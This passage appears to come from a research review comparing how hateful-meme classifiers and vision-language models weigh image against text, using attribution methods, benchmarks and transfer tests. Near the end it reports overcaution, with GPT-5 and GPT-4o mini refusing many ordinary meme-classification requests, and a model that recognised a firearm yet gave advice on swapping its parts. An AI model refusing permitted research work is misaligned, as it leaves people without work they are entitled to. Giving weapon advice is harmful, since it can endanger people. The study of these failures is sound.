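The number of possible sets doubles with every added part, so 40 parts would need about a trillion runs of the model. Parcalabescu and Frank instead sample 2p + 1 random sets for p parts, which is 81 sets for 40 parts. This makes the score for a single item approximate, but the errors largely average out over a dataset. To hide a word, they replace it with a mask symbol, and to hide a patch, they turn it black. They also adjust the number of patches to the length of the text so that neither modality has many more parts than the other. Most items get 16 patches.

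Unlike the Perceptual Score, MM-SHAP uses only the model's output and ignores whether it is correct, so it can measure even a model that fails completely. A version of the image-text model ALBEF that was fine-tuned to answer questions could no longer match captions to pictures and accepted every caption. MM-SHAP still gave it a text share of about 62%. But a share near 50% doesn't mean that a model uses either input well.

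It doesn't show that the model combines them, either. The next table shows the hate scores that two imaginary classifiers give one meme. For simplicity, the whole text is one part and the whole picture is the other.

| What the classifier sees | Combining classifier | Adding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Text only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Picture only | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
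| Shapley value of the text | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of the picture | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the combining classifier, the text adds 0.1 if it comes before the picture and 0.5 if it comes after, an average of 0.3. In the adding classifier, the text adds 0.3 in either order. The text's share is 60% in both, although 0.4 of the combining classifier's total rise of 0.5 occurs only when both inputs are present. The Shapley calculation splits that 0.4 equally between the text and the picture.

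Calculating interactions separately can recover this information. *Lluna* (2026), which studies models that must cope with missing inputs, did this for a task with audio, video and subtitles. On average, the subtitles' Shapley value was almost zero, yet they interacted positively with both the audio and the video. The paper adds that such values describe how a fixed model uses its inputs, not what would happen if someone trained a new model without one of them.

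The number of parts each input is divided into can also change the result. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) compared summing Shapley values for each modality, as MM-SHAP does, with averaging them per frame or word for questions about videos. VideoLLaMA3, which received up to 180 frames, appeared to rely strongly on the video when the values were summed, but only a little when they were averaged. Each frame mattered much less than each word on average, but there were many more frames.

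One way to avoid this problem is to treat each modality as a single part. The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) does this for video, audio and text, and text had the largest Shapley value in all nine models it tested. For Gemini 2.5 on the benchmark's synthetic items, the values were 0.26 for text and 0.18 for vision. But the benchmark uses accuracy as the payoff, which brings back the problem of wrong answers, and it corrupts inputs instead of removing them.

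Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, object that masking creates artefacts and that MM-SHAP discards interactions. They instead divide a model's information into what only one input provides, what both provide, and what only their combination provides. This isolates joint information, which is all the information in an XOR dataset. However, their final contribution score compares only the amounts unique to each input. For a perfect XOR classifier, both amounts are zero, so the score is undefined.

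Different methods can give conflicting results for the same model. Gat and colleagues' results with the Perceptual Score suggested that LXMERT relied more on the question than on the photograph in VQA v2. Parcalabescu and Frank used MM-SHAP and found that text had a nearly balanced share of 51.5% on the same kind of questions, but only 41.9% when LXMERT had to detect small errors in captions. They conclude that LXMERT leans towards images and that Gat and colleagues were wrong. Their evidence comes mainly from the caption task, so part of the disagreement is due to the difference in tasks.

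### Gradient attribution

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input feature changed very slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, and the same calculation can give a gradient for each word or image region. This takes much less computation than running the model on many masked versions of a meme.

But the effect of a tiny change can differ greatly from the effect of removing an input. Suppose a classifier's score is a text feature, capped at 1, plus a quarter of a picture feature. If a meme has a text feature of 3 and a picture feature of 1, a small change to the text doesn't affect the score because the text feature is well above the cap, so all the gradient is on the picture. However, removing the text would lower the score by 1 and removing the picture would lower it by 0.25, so by that measure the text accounts for 80% of the total effect.

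Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The result depends on the choice of neutral input, and Amit and colleagues also criticise the method as noisy. No gradient method of this kind separately measures how much of the output depends on the combination of text and image.

### Why two studies of hateful memes disagree

Hee and colleagues used plain gradients to compare the modalities in VisualBERT and in ViLBERT, a similar pretrained model. They normalised the gradients, summed them separately over each meme's words and image regions, and averaged the totals over 500 memes. The image total was larger in both models, and they concluded that the image contributes more to the classification. Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values in *Text or Image?* and found that text contributed far more.

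| | Hee and colleagues | Aggarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | VisualBERT and ViLBERT, in which text and image features interact over many layers | A text encoder (RoBERTa) and an image encoder (ResNet), joined near the end |
| Quantity | Effect of a tiny change | Effect of masking |
| Number of parts | About 14 words and 100 image regions | About as many image patches as text tokens |
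| Data | Hateful Memes | Hateful Memes, MAMI and HarMeme, a set about COVID-19 and US politics |
| Result | Image 7.7, text 3.0 (VisualBERT); image 4.1, text 3.2 (ViLBERT) | Text 83%, or 52% after training with captions |

As Hee and colleagues acknowledge, their result could largely reflect the fact that there are more image regions than words. Dividing VisualBERT's totals by 14 words and 100 regions gives about 0.21 per word and 0.08 per region. For ViLBERT, the figures are 0.23 and 0.04. This correction is rough, since the models split some words into pieces, but it puts text ahead of images in both models, reversing the order of the totals. Neither measure is more correct, because the total reflects how strongly the output responds to a whole modality and the average reflects its response to a typical word or region.

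Hee and colleagues also cite *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (2021) as support. That study hid parts of the text or image and tested how well pretrained models could fill them in with and without the other input. The models used images to fill in missing words more than they used words to fill in missing parts of images. Filling in missing input is a different task from judging hate, so the study offers little support.

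Aggarwal and colleagues avoided the imbalance in parts by cutting each picture into roughly as many patches as the text had tokens, such as 16 patches for 14 tokens. Their 83% therefore can't come from a larger number of text parts. But it describes only one type of model. They trained VisualBERT for other experiments but didn't calculate Shapley values for it. Unlike MM-SHAP, the algorithm in their paper also adds the values with their signs, so positive and negative contributions within a modality could cancel and distort the share.

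The fall to 52% is harder to interpret. Aggarwal and colleagues used another model to describe each picture, added the description to the meme's text and retrained the classifier. The text's share fell even though the text now contained information from the picture. They suggest that the description led the classifier to look for matching parts of the picture. If so, this didn't help the classifier, whose macro-F1 on Hateful Memes fell from 0.62 to 0.48. The share could also have fallen just because the classifier had learned less from the text.

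Both the method and the model probably affect the result. Aggarwal and colleagues cite another gradient study, by Guo, Vishwamitra and colleagues, which found the image about twice as important as the text in classifiers tested on COVID-19 memes. Running both methods on the same classifier, with the same parts, would show how much they still disagree.

Hee and colleagues' result supports only the claim that small changes across all the image regions affect VisualBERT and ViLBERT more than small changes across all the words. Aggarwal and colleagues found that masking text changes the output of one late-fusion classifier much more than masking the picture does. These findings are compatible, but neither shows that a classifier used the combined meaning of text and image. EMAP and the flip rates from counterfactual pairs are better tests of that.

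| Method | Question it answers | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unimodal baseline | How well can one modality predict the labels? | Doesn't show what a model given both modalities uses |
| Blanking a modality | Does accuracy fall without this input? | Blank inputs are unlike anything in training |
| Perceptual Score | Does accuracy depend on having the right text or picture? | Misses reliance that leads to wrong answers, and can't detect interaction |
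| EMAP | Does the model need interactions to get its answers right? | Doesn't show which modality dominates, and scores many unnatural pairs |
| MM-SHAP | What share of the output's changes comes from each modality under masking? | Splits joint effects between the modalities, and depends on masking and the number of parts |
| Gradient attribution | Which input would change the output most if it changed slightly? | A tiny change can have a very different effect from removal, and totals depend on the number of parts |

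## What do the tests show about fine-tuned classifiers?

When Facebook AI released Hateful Memes in 2020, adding the picture to a text-only classifier barely improved its score. Fine-tuned models have since come close to human performance on the dataset. The table shows accuracy and AUROC in percent, and the 2020 figures are Kiela and colleagues' baselines.

| Classifier | Year | Accuracy | AUROC |
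|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only (detected objects) | 2020 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| Text only (BERT) | 2020 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Late fusion (average of a text score and a picture score) | 2020 | 63.2 | 69.3 |
| MMBT, early fusion with whole-picture features | 2020 | 62.8 | 69.5 |
| MMBT, early fusion with detected objects | 2020 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
| VisualBERT, also pretrained on captioned photographs | 2020 | 69.5 | 75.4 |
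| RGCL, built on CLIP | 2024 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 2025 | 78.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned with LMM-RGCL | 2025 | 82.1 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned with ProKDA | 2026 | 83.5 | – |
| Trained annotators | 2020 | 84.7 | – |

Late fusion beat text alone by 0.4 points, or four memes in a thousand. That is less than the standard deviation of the text-only model's results across training runs, which was 1.4 points. Later papers, such as Zhong's *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), often give 64.7% as the best baseline accuracy, but that figure comes from an earlier version of Kiela and colleagues' paper.

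Kiela and colleagues concluded that more advanced fusion worked better, but the two MMBT results suggest that the choice of picture features also matters. MMBT lets text and picture features interact, yet with whole-picture features it did no better than BERT. It gained five points when it received features of the objects in the picture instead. Those features were almost useless on their own, so the gain probably came from using them together with the text. A model can't combine the text with an object in the picture if its picture features don't make that object easy to find.

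### The competition

The competition used a second test set that had no memes hateful in one modality alone, so its scores cannot be compared directly with the baselines. According to Kiela and colleagues' 2021 competition report, the winner, Ron Zhu, reached an AUROC of 84.5% and an accuracy of 73.2%. Zhu combined several pretrained image-text models and gave them labels for the people and things in each picture, including people's apparent race and gender. Lippe and colleagues came fourth with an AUROC of 80.5%, using an ensemble of models based on UNITER, an early-fusion model similar to VisualBERT.

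Zhong reported much higher figures, 92.3% AUROC and 86.8% accuracy, and also called the entry the winner. Most of the advantage came from how the dataset's makers built it. Zhong searched for groups of three memes in which one shared its picture with the second and its text with the third. Labelling the first meme as the only hateful one was about 98% accurate on such groups in the validation data. These groups made up about 40% of the validation and test memes. Zhong used this rule to label test memes and then trained on them. The organisers disqualified solutions of this kind. Zhong's accuracy was higher than that of trained annotators largely because the method compared memes with one another, which a moderator who sees a single post can't do.

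### Fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

*Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced LMM-RGCL, which also trains a vision-language model to give similar features to similar memes with the same label. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProKDA, which teaches a model background knowledge about the training memes before teaching it to classify them. ProKDA's accuracy of 83.5% is 1.2 percentage points below the annotators', a difference that could be due to chance.

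General-purpose models have not made task-specific training unnecessary. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) describes a test of current models without such training on the 354 test memes of HarMeme, the set about COVID-19 and US politics. One of them, Kimi K2.6, ranked harmful memes above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance.

ProKDA's accuracy of 83.5% is also above the 80% ceiling estimated earlier for a model that sees only the text, so it very likely uses the pictures in at least some memes, but the accuracy doesn't show how often. If the 1,000 test memes contain 200 pairs with the same text and opposite labels, ProKDA's 165 errors could fall in 165 different pairs. It would then get both memes right in only 35 pairs, a correct flip rate of 17.5%. If all the errors fell outside these pairs, the rate would be 100%.

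Saha and colleagues also found low flip rates in fine-tuned models other than Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL changed its answer on 25.3% of the same-text pairs from Hateful Memes, and InternVL3 did so on 31.3%. InternVL3 had the highest correct flip rate of the three models, at 28.8%.

ProKDA's remaining mistakes fit this pattern, though Xu and colleagues describe only a few. They found that the errors came mainly from memes with no openly insulting words or clear target. In one meme, an ordinary caption about vegetable soup is insulting only because the people in the picture have intellectual disabilities. Xu and colleagues add that human annotators may also get such memes wrong.

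### A test with well-known figures

Aggarwal and colleagues made confounders to find out which modality a classifier relies on. They selected 100 hateful memes that showed well-known people. For each image confounder, they kept the text and replaced the person with another well-known person. For each text confounder, they kept the picture and changed the text with Polyjuice, a program that writes altered versions of sentences.

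They then tested the late-fusion classifier whose Shapley values the previous section described. When trained on Hateful Memes, it had a macro-F1 of 0.75 on text confounders and 0.43 on image confounders. The gap was smaller when it was trained on MAMI (0.39 against 0.17) and almost absent with HarMeme (0.45 against 0.42).

A classifier that relies on text would produce a gap in this direction, because its answer can change when a confounder replaces the text but stays the same when a confounder replaces the image.

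The size of the lower score fits this explanation. Suppose the image set consists of the 100 hateful memes and their 100 image confounders. A classifier that ignored the images would then be right half the time, and its macro-F1 would lie between 0.33 and 0.50, depending on how many texts it flagged (0.43 if it flagged 85% of them). The 0.17 after training on MAMI is below this range, so either that classifier often flagged the confounder and not the hateful meme, or the set has a different balance of labels.

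Missing knowledge could also explain part of the gap. Replacing one famous face with another may hardly change the features from ResNet, the classifier's image encoder, and the classifier may have no information about who either person is. Aggarwal and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a caption and the person's name to the text. The scores of the classifier trained on Hateful Memes stayed almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.41, so failure to recognise the face was not the only problem. The classifier may still have lacked the information needed to connect the name to the meme's meaning.

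One passage of the paper describes the benign confounders in Hateful Memes as labeled "hateful", although they are harmless by definition. This is probably an error in the description and not in the experiment, because the paper also reports that 37.56% of the memes in the dataset are hateful, and that share would be much higher if the confounders were counted as hateful.

The more serious limitation is that Aggarwal and colleagues ran this test on only one late-fusion model. Lippe and colleagues' results suggest the problem is wider, since their early-fusion classifier also struggled when the picture changed but the text stayed the same. Neither result shows how ProKDA or another recent model would do on the 100 memes.

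### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A shortcut that works in one dataset should fail in another where the same words or pictures no longer predict hate. Aggarwal and colleagues trained three classifiers on each of three datasets and tested them on all three datasets. Each cell gives macro-F1 for VisualBERT, UNITER and the late-fusion model, in that order.

| Trained on | Tested on HarMeme | Tested on MAMI | Tested on Hateful Memes |
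|---|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.47 |
| MAMI | 0.39 / 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.85 / 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.45 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.44 / 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.62 |

Scores were on average 0.29 lower on a new dataset than on the training dataset, and many were no better than guessing. Random guessing would score about 0.50 on MAMI and Hateful Memes, whose test sets are balanced. Labeling every meme in HarMeme harmless would score about 0.42.

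Aggarwal and colleagues compared these results with those of a text-only BERT classifier, which they trained on about 107,000 posts from nine collections of written hate speech and no memes. Given only the memes' text, it had an average macro-F1 of 0.51 over the three test sets. The meme classifiers averaged 0.52 for VisualBERT, 0.55 for UNITER and 0.47 for the late-fusion model, using the better of the two results from training on other datasets. They concluded that the meme classifiers generalise through the memes' text.

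That conclusion is too strong, because two classifiers that both perform near chance can get equal scores without having learned the same thing. BERT was also trained on different data, and far more of it. A fairer comparison would train the same classifier on the same memes with and without the pictures, then test both versions on a new dataset.

### Memes in the wild

In *Memes in the Wild*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) took classifiers trained on Hateful Memes and tested them on memes from Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Hateful Memes includes a transcript of each meme's text, but software has to read the text from Pinterest images. To separate the effect of reading errors from the effect of new memes, the researchers also tested the classifiers on Hateful Memes with text read by software. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class.

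| Classifier | Hateful Memes, supplied text | Hateful Memes, text read by software | Pinterest, text read by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (BERT) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Late fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Picture only | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| Simple classifier on CLIP's picture features | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The text-only classifier's loss came entirely from reading errors, since its score didn't fall further on Pinterest memes. Late fusion lost little from reading errors and much more from the switch to Pinterest memes. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were only text and 7% were screenshots, two kinds that Hateful Memes lacks.

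The CLIP classifier had no separate text input and still transferred best, which is evidence against the idea that only text carries over to new memes. But CLIP can recognise words in images, so this doesn't prove that it used more than the text. Kirk and colleagues also labelled the Pinterest memes by search term, counting results for terms such as "sexist memes" as hateful and results for "cute", "food" or "maths" as harmless. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising topics.

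All the scores are low. About 37% of the memes in each sample were hateful, so flagging every meme would give an F1 of 0.54. Only the CLIP classifier beat that on both datasets.

### Saha and colleagues' transfer table

Saha and colleagues ran a larger comparison with Hateful Memes, their own MuPHI benchmark, Harm-C (COVID-19 memes) and Harm-P (political memes). They tested RGCL, ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and ProCap, which uses a vision-language model to describe each picture for a text classifier. In each cell below, the first number is macro-F1 (out of 100) after training and testing on the same dataset, and the second is the average macro-F1 after training on each of the other three.

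| Tested on | ProCap | RGCL | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 89.6 / 48.2 | 90.2 / 30.9 | 91.6 / 75.8 |
| Hateful Memes | 61.2 / 49.7 | 58.8 / 50.0 | 62.1 / 59.2 |
| Harm-C | 80.8 / 44.6 | 76.2 / 29.4 | 76.9 / 60.1 |
| Harm-P | 88.1 / 42.1 | 89.5 / 41.1 | 64.2 / 54.0 |

Saha and colleagues measure the drop differently, by testing one trained classifier on its own dataset and on the others. ProCap trained on Harm-C, for instance, scores 80.8 on Harm-C but 47.3 on Hateful Memes, a drop of 33.5 points. But ProCap reaches only 61.2 on Hateful Memes even when trained on that dataset. So 19.6 points of the drop reflect a harder test, and the other 13.9 come from training on Harm-C instead of Hateful Memes.

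With Qwen2.5-VL, the drop in score from training on a different dataset can disappear. The version trained on Harm-C scored 64.7 on Hateful Memes, higher than the macro-F1 of 62.1 that Saha and colleagues reported for the version trained on Hateful Memes itself. This is probably because the second version did unusually badly. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same dataset and reported a macro-F1 of 75.2. If a better-trained model is the right comparison, the table understates how much a classifier loses by training on a different dataset.

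Some of RGCL's results are too low to be explained by a simple failure to generalise. After training on Harm-C, it scored 20.3 on MuPHI, whereas labelling every MuPHI meme harmful would score about 29, so it must have been wrong more often than right. Either something it had learned to associate with harm was more common in MuPHI's harmless memes, or there was an error in the evaluation.

### How much of the drop comes from shortcuts?

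The datasets define harm differently, so a classifier that perfectly applied one dataset's definition would still make errors on another. Under the Hateful Memes definition, for example, an attack on a politician's conduct is not hate speech. Suppose half of the memes in a test set are labeled harmful, and 40% of those are such attacks. A classifier that perfectly applied the Hateful Memes definition would label all of these attacks as not hateful, and its macro-F1 would be 0.79. A racist meme that has nothing to do with women is hateful in Hateful Memes but not misogynous in MAMI.

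Class balance affects scores less. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful memes and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has a macro-F1 of 0.80 when half the test memes are hateful, and 0.77 when only 26% are, as in HarMeme. Researchers choose the balance for different reasons. *Feels Bad Man* (2022) tested a UNITER model, trained on Hateful Memes, on memes from the forum 4chan. Its test set had 750 hateful and 1,001 harmless memes because most memes on social media are harmless.

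A classifier may also flag too many or too few memes on a new dataset while still ranking them well. AUROC measures only the ranking, and Mei and colleagues found large drops in AUROC too. Qwen2-VL-7B's AUROC on HarMeme was 91.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on that dataset, but 63.0% after fine-tuning on Hateful Memes. It was 64.8% without any fine-tuning, so training on Hateful Memes hadn't helped the model rank HarMeme's memes.

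Mei and colleagues' other results help distinguish what a model fails to represent from what it represents but fails to apply. They tested a model trained with LMM-RGCL on one dataset against another dataset in two ways. First they used the model's learned classifier. Then, without changing the model, they classified each meme by a vote among the labels of the most similar memes in the new dataset's training set.

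| AUROC on the new dataset | HarMeme (trained on Hateful Memes) | Hateful Memes (trained on HarMeme) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| Vote of similar labelled memes | 88.8 | 77.1 |
| Model trained on the new dataset | 93.2 | 91.1 |

On HarMeme, the vote recovered 31 of the 35 points lost. The model's features already separated most of HarMeme's harmful and harmless memes, and it mainly lacked information about which kinds of meme HarMeme's annotators had called harmful. This suggests that the loss came more from differences in definitions and topics than from an inability to use the picture. But the vote can introduce new shortcuts. Saha and colleagues point out that the same political figures and events recur in the training and test sets of such datasets, so a similar meme may have the right label just because it shows the same politician.

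On Hateful Memes, the vote recovered only 18 of the 32 points. Similar memes are less reliable for predicting the label there, since a hateful meme's closest neighbours may include its own harmless confounders. Some of the remaining loss could therefore come from meaning that depends on text and image together, though HarMeme also has few training examples about many of the groups that Hateful Memes covers.

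A transfer drop alone is therefore weak evidence of a unimodal shortcut. Annotators could strengthen the evidence by relabelling HarMeme's test memes under the Hateful Memes definition. Any part of the drop that disappeared would be due to the difference in definitions. Testing the classifier on pairs built from the relabelled memes, with the same text but different pictures, could then show how much of the remaining drop came from ignoring the picture.

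## Do large vision-language models still judge image and text separately?

A vision-language model that judges a meme's text and image separately might follow an either-part rule, which calls the meme hateful if the text or the image is hateful by itself. When asked only whether a post is hateful, some models perform similarly to this rule, while others do much better. The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model.

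### The either-part rule on H-VLI

Sun and colleagues' benchmark, H-VLI, can test this directly because each of its 5,569 image-text pairs has a three-label code. Some pairs come from MMHS150K, a set of Twitter posts collected by searching for hateful keywords. Few of those posts have harmless-sounding text, so Sun and colleagues added pairs with machine-written text. For pattern 001, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword stereotypes and metaphors until they sounded harmless, then paired each one with a random picture of the group it was about. For 010, 100 and 110, models wrote texts such as a comment condemning a hateful picture.

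Three annotators judged each pair as a whole, but Qwen models supplied the labels for the text alone and the image alone. The researchers discarded 3,233 of the 8,802 candidates, mostly because the annotators disagreed, so the finished benchmark contains few ambiguous posts.

Sun and colleagues divide the patterns into three groups: Easy (000, 011, 101 and 111), Normal (100 and 010, where one part is hateful but the pair is not) and Hard (001 and 110). The either-part rule is right on every Easy pair and wrong on all the others. It scores about 61% overall because 719 of the 1,172 test pairs with a published breakdown are Easy.

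The table compares this rule and three others with models that Sun and colleagues tested on a yes-or-no version of the task. They published the scores in July 2026, but the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Rule or model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful if either part is hateful | 100 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Hateful if the text is hateful | 94 | 59 | 0 | 72 |
| Always "hateful" | 50 | 0 | 60 | 39 |
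| Always "not hateful" | 50 | 100 | 40 | 61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.9 | 31.8 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5 | 93.6 | 50.7 | 24.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 94.3 | 47.0 | 31.5 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 39.5 | 61.5 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 61.3 | 78.1 | 81.9 |

GPT-5-mini comes closest to the either-part rule, and usually makes both of the mistakes that the rule predicts. Its score on Hard is far below what it would get by giving either answer every time, so it isn't guessing. It got 148 of the 169 Hard pairs in the full test set wrong. Only 66 of the Hard pairs are 110, so at least 82 of the errors were 001 pairs that it passed, out of about 100 such pairs. Its recall shows that it missed 102 hateful pairs in the whole test set, so at least 46 of the errors were 110 pairs that it wrongly flagged, out of 66.

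Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the rule much less well. It missed only 32 hateful pairs in the whole test, so it must have caught at least two thirds of the 001 pairs. It was weaker on the Normal group, where it flagged 39% of the pairs as hateful, although none were.

For example, GPT-4o wrongly flagged a post whose text condemned the transphobic meme in its picture. It also failed to flag a remark about "weeds in the white roses" over a picture of people, where "weeds" meant those who were not white.

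A model may answer an H-VLI item wrongly because it judged the text or image differently from the Qwen models that labelled them, rather than because it failed to combine the two. For example, if GPT-5-mini classified a text as harmless and Qwen-Plus had labelled it hateful, the pair would have a different code under GPT-5-mini's classification. This could explain some errors, but probably not a score of 12.4%, because the annotators' label for the pair would still be the same.

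### A different question, a different score

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to choose among six classes: not hateful, racist, sexist, homophobic, religious hate and other hate. This test is stricter because a model that recognises hate but names the wrong kind gets no credit. Yet some models did far better on the Hard group.

| Score on Hard | Yes-or-no task | Six classes |
|---|---|---|
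| GPT-5-mini | 12.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 | 24.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 31.5 | 40.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1 | 74.6 |

GPT-5's two scores come from different sets of pairs because it refused to answer about 22% of the test items, and Sun and colleagues left refusals out of the scores. Its Hard score is based on 117 answers in the yes-or-no task and 91 in the six-class task. If refusals counted as errors, the scores would be 17% and 37%, so the gap would shrink but not disappear. GPT-5-mini's score also quadrupled, even though it did not refuse any items.

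The list of categories may have made the models check for particular kinds of prejudice, or simply made them more likely to flag a post. GPT-5-mini's score on Normal hardly changed (31.8% and 29.8%), so it did not get better at recognising when the image or text makes the other harmless. Its gain probably came from catching more 001 pairs. In either case, the yes-or-no score underestimates how well the model can use the combined meaning. A model that scores low with one prompt may show more ability with another.

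### MuPHI: flagging almost everything

H-VLI mixes many kinds of post, while in Saha and colleagues' MuPHI all the harm comes from combining image and text. MuPHI's harmful memes are based on 1,400 picture descriptions with captions that other researchers wrote to test whether image generators could be made to produce harmful memes from harmless-looking prompts. Saha and colleagues dropped 111 descriptions that were too abstract to draw reliably, and two annotators checked every finished meme for problems such as badly placed text or a meaning that depended on one culture. This left 659 harmful and 971 harmless memes.

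In a 2026 test, Saha and colleagues gave seven models 96 memes, half of them harmful, with a plain prompt asking whether each meme was harmful. GPT-5.5 had a macro-F1 of 81.1. The six open models scored between 45.9 and 67.3, and the largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored lowest. On Hateful Memes, with the same kind of prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 71.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B was the best open model, at 63.1.

The open models, whose macro-F1 was near 50, mostly flagged too many memes rather than guessing. They caught 87.5% to 97.8% of the harmful memes but correctly passed only 15% to 47.9% of the harmless ones. A model that flags 90% of the harmful memes and 80% of the harmless ones, for example, would have a macro-F1 of only 49 on a balanced test. GPT-5.5 erred in the opposite direction, passing 43 of the 48 harmless memes but catching only 35 of the 48 harmful ones.

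Saha and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini grade the open models' explanations on several points, comparing each with an explanation that human annotators had checked and corrected. The open models described the picture and the text adequately in at least 87.5% of cases. They did worse at explaining how the two fit together, and worst at identifying why the meme was harmful or harmless. With the plain prompt, this last score ranged from 52.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to 76.0% for InternVL3-8B.

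In one harmful meme, the text "look like a million bucks" appears over a machine with banknotes coming out of it. A model described the banknotes correctly and recognised the phrase as a compliment, but did not connect them to counterfeiting and classified the meme as harmless. Saha and colleagues conclude that the models recognise each part but fail to combine them.

The example is a missed harm, however, while the open models' typical error was a false alarm. The grading is also weaker evidence about the cause of errors than it seems. The reference explanation for a harmless meme describes a harmless intent, so a model that wrongly flags the meme will usually get a low grade for its reasoning too. The low reasoning grades therefore partly count the wrong verdicts a second time. The high grades for description are more informative, because they make it unlikely that the models failed to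 see the picture or read the text.

### Flip rates without training

Saha and colleagues used 457 counterfactual pairs from MuPHI, where the text changes, and 1,050 from Hateful Memes, where the picture changes. The flip rate was below 50% in almost every combination of model and prompt. The correct flip rate never exceeded about 35% on MuPHI or 25% on Hateful Memes.

These low flip rates probably describe open models and do not include GPT-5.5, the strongest model that Saha and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 got 72.9% of harmful and 89.6% of harmless test memes right, so its error rates were 27.1% and 10.4%. At those rates, it would get at least one meme wrong in at most 37.5% of pairs and both right in at least 62.5%, which is far above the reported maximum.

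Over-flagging can also produce low flip rates. The model in the earlier example flags 90% of harmful memes and 80% of harmless ones. If its errors were independent, its flip rate would be 26% and its correct flip rate 18%. It might use both the image and the text of every meme and still flag most of them.

Saha and colleagues argue that low rates on both kinds of pair rule out a bias towards either modality, because each kind tests for a shortcut that the other misses. That conclusion is too strong, since a text-only model that flagged most texts would also have low rates on both. But the results fit a general tendency to flag memes, combined with a weak ability to interpret image and text together, better than they fit a simple rule based on one modality.

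### When a model judges each part correctly

A tester has to ask a model about the image, the text and the combination to tell whether it misjudges the parts or the two together. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple researchers, did this for eleven models with 8,187 image-text pairs in 15 categories of harm. It used real photographs and human graders, and distinguished safe, borderline and unsafe content.

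Accuracy was above 90% when the image or text alone gave a clear signal, and between 20% and 55% when the answer depended on reading the two together. In 34% of the errors on image-text pairs, the model had judged the image and the text correctly when given each separately, so these are the clearest cases of a failure to combine them. In the other 66%, the model had also misjudged the image, the text or both, so the failure to combine them may not have been the main problem.

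Saha and colleagues point out that most of VLSU's separate images and texts are labelled borderline, so it is not a pure test of harm from harmless parts. VLSU also supplies the text separately instead of printing it on the picture, so a model does not have to read a meme's lettering. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) add another useful control by pairing their image-text items with text-only versions. They built the benchmark because a model's safety behaviour can depend on unimodal shortcuts instead of what the user's image and text mean together.

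In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond after they recognise something dangerous in a picture. Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of harmful requests when the text stated the danger, but to only 53.3% when the danger was in the picture. In one case, a user asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", and the model identified the item in the picture as a firearm but still gave advice.

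Xiao and colleagues then inspected 200 unsafe responses. In 37% the model seemed to ignore the dangerous element, and in 63% it addressed the element but not what it implied. Answering a request is a different task from classifying a meme, but the second result is consistent with Saha and colleagues' finding that a model can describe a picture correctly without using it in its decision.

Models can still fail on some memes because they miss something in the picture. In Xu and colleagues' example about vegetable soup, the model did not recognise that the people pictured had intellectual disabilities. Without that information, better reasoning about how the image and text combine would not have helped.

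### Do safety refusals respond to one part at a time?

A model may also refuse to judge a meme. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for a step-by-step analysis and a verdict on each of 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set. The model refused 144 times.

To find the cause, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the picture from each of these memes again, without the separate text, and asked the model to analyse its content. The model refused 72 pictures and accepted 72. The researchers attributed the blocking of the first group of memes to the picture and of the second group to the text. They concluded that the model has two filters, one for pictures and one for text, that block a meme before the model can consider the picture and text together.

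Their experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because they never sent the text alone. The table shows how the study would classify several possible causes.

| Possible cause of the original refusal | Likely response to the picture alone | Trigger recorded by the study |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | Refuses | Picture |
| The separate text | Accepts | Text |
| The combination of picture and separate text | Accepts | Text |
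| The instruction to look for hateful memes | Accepts | Text |
| The words printed on the picture | Refuses | Picture |

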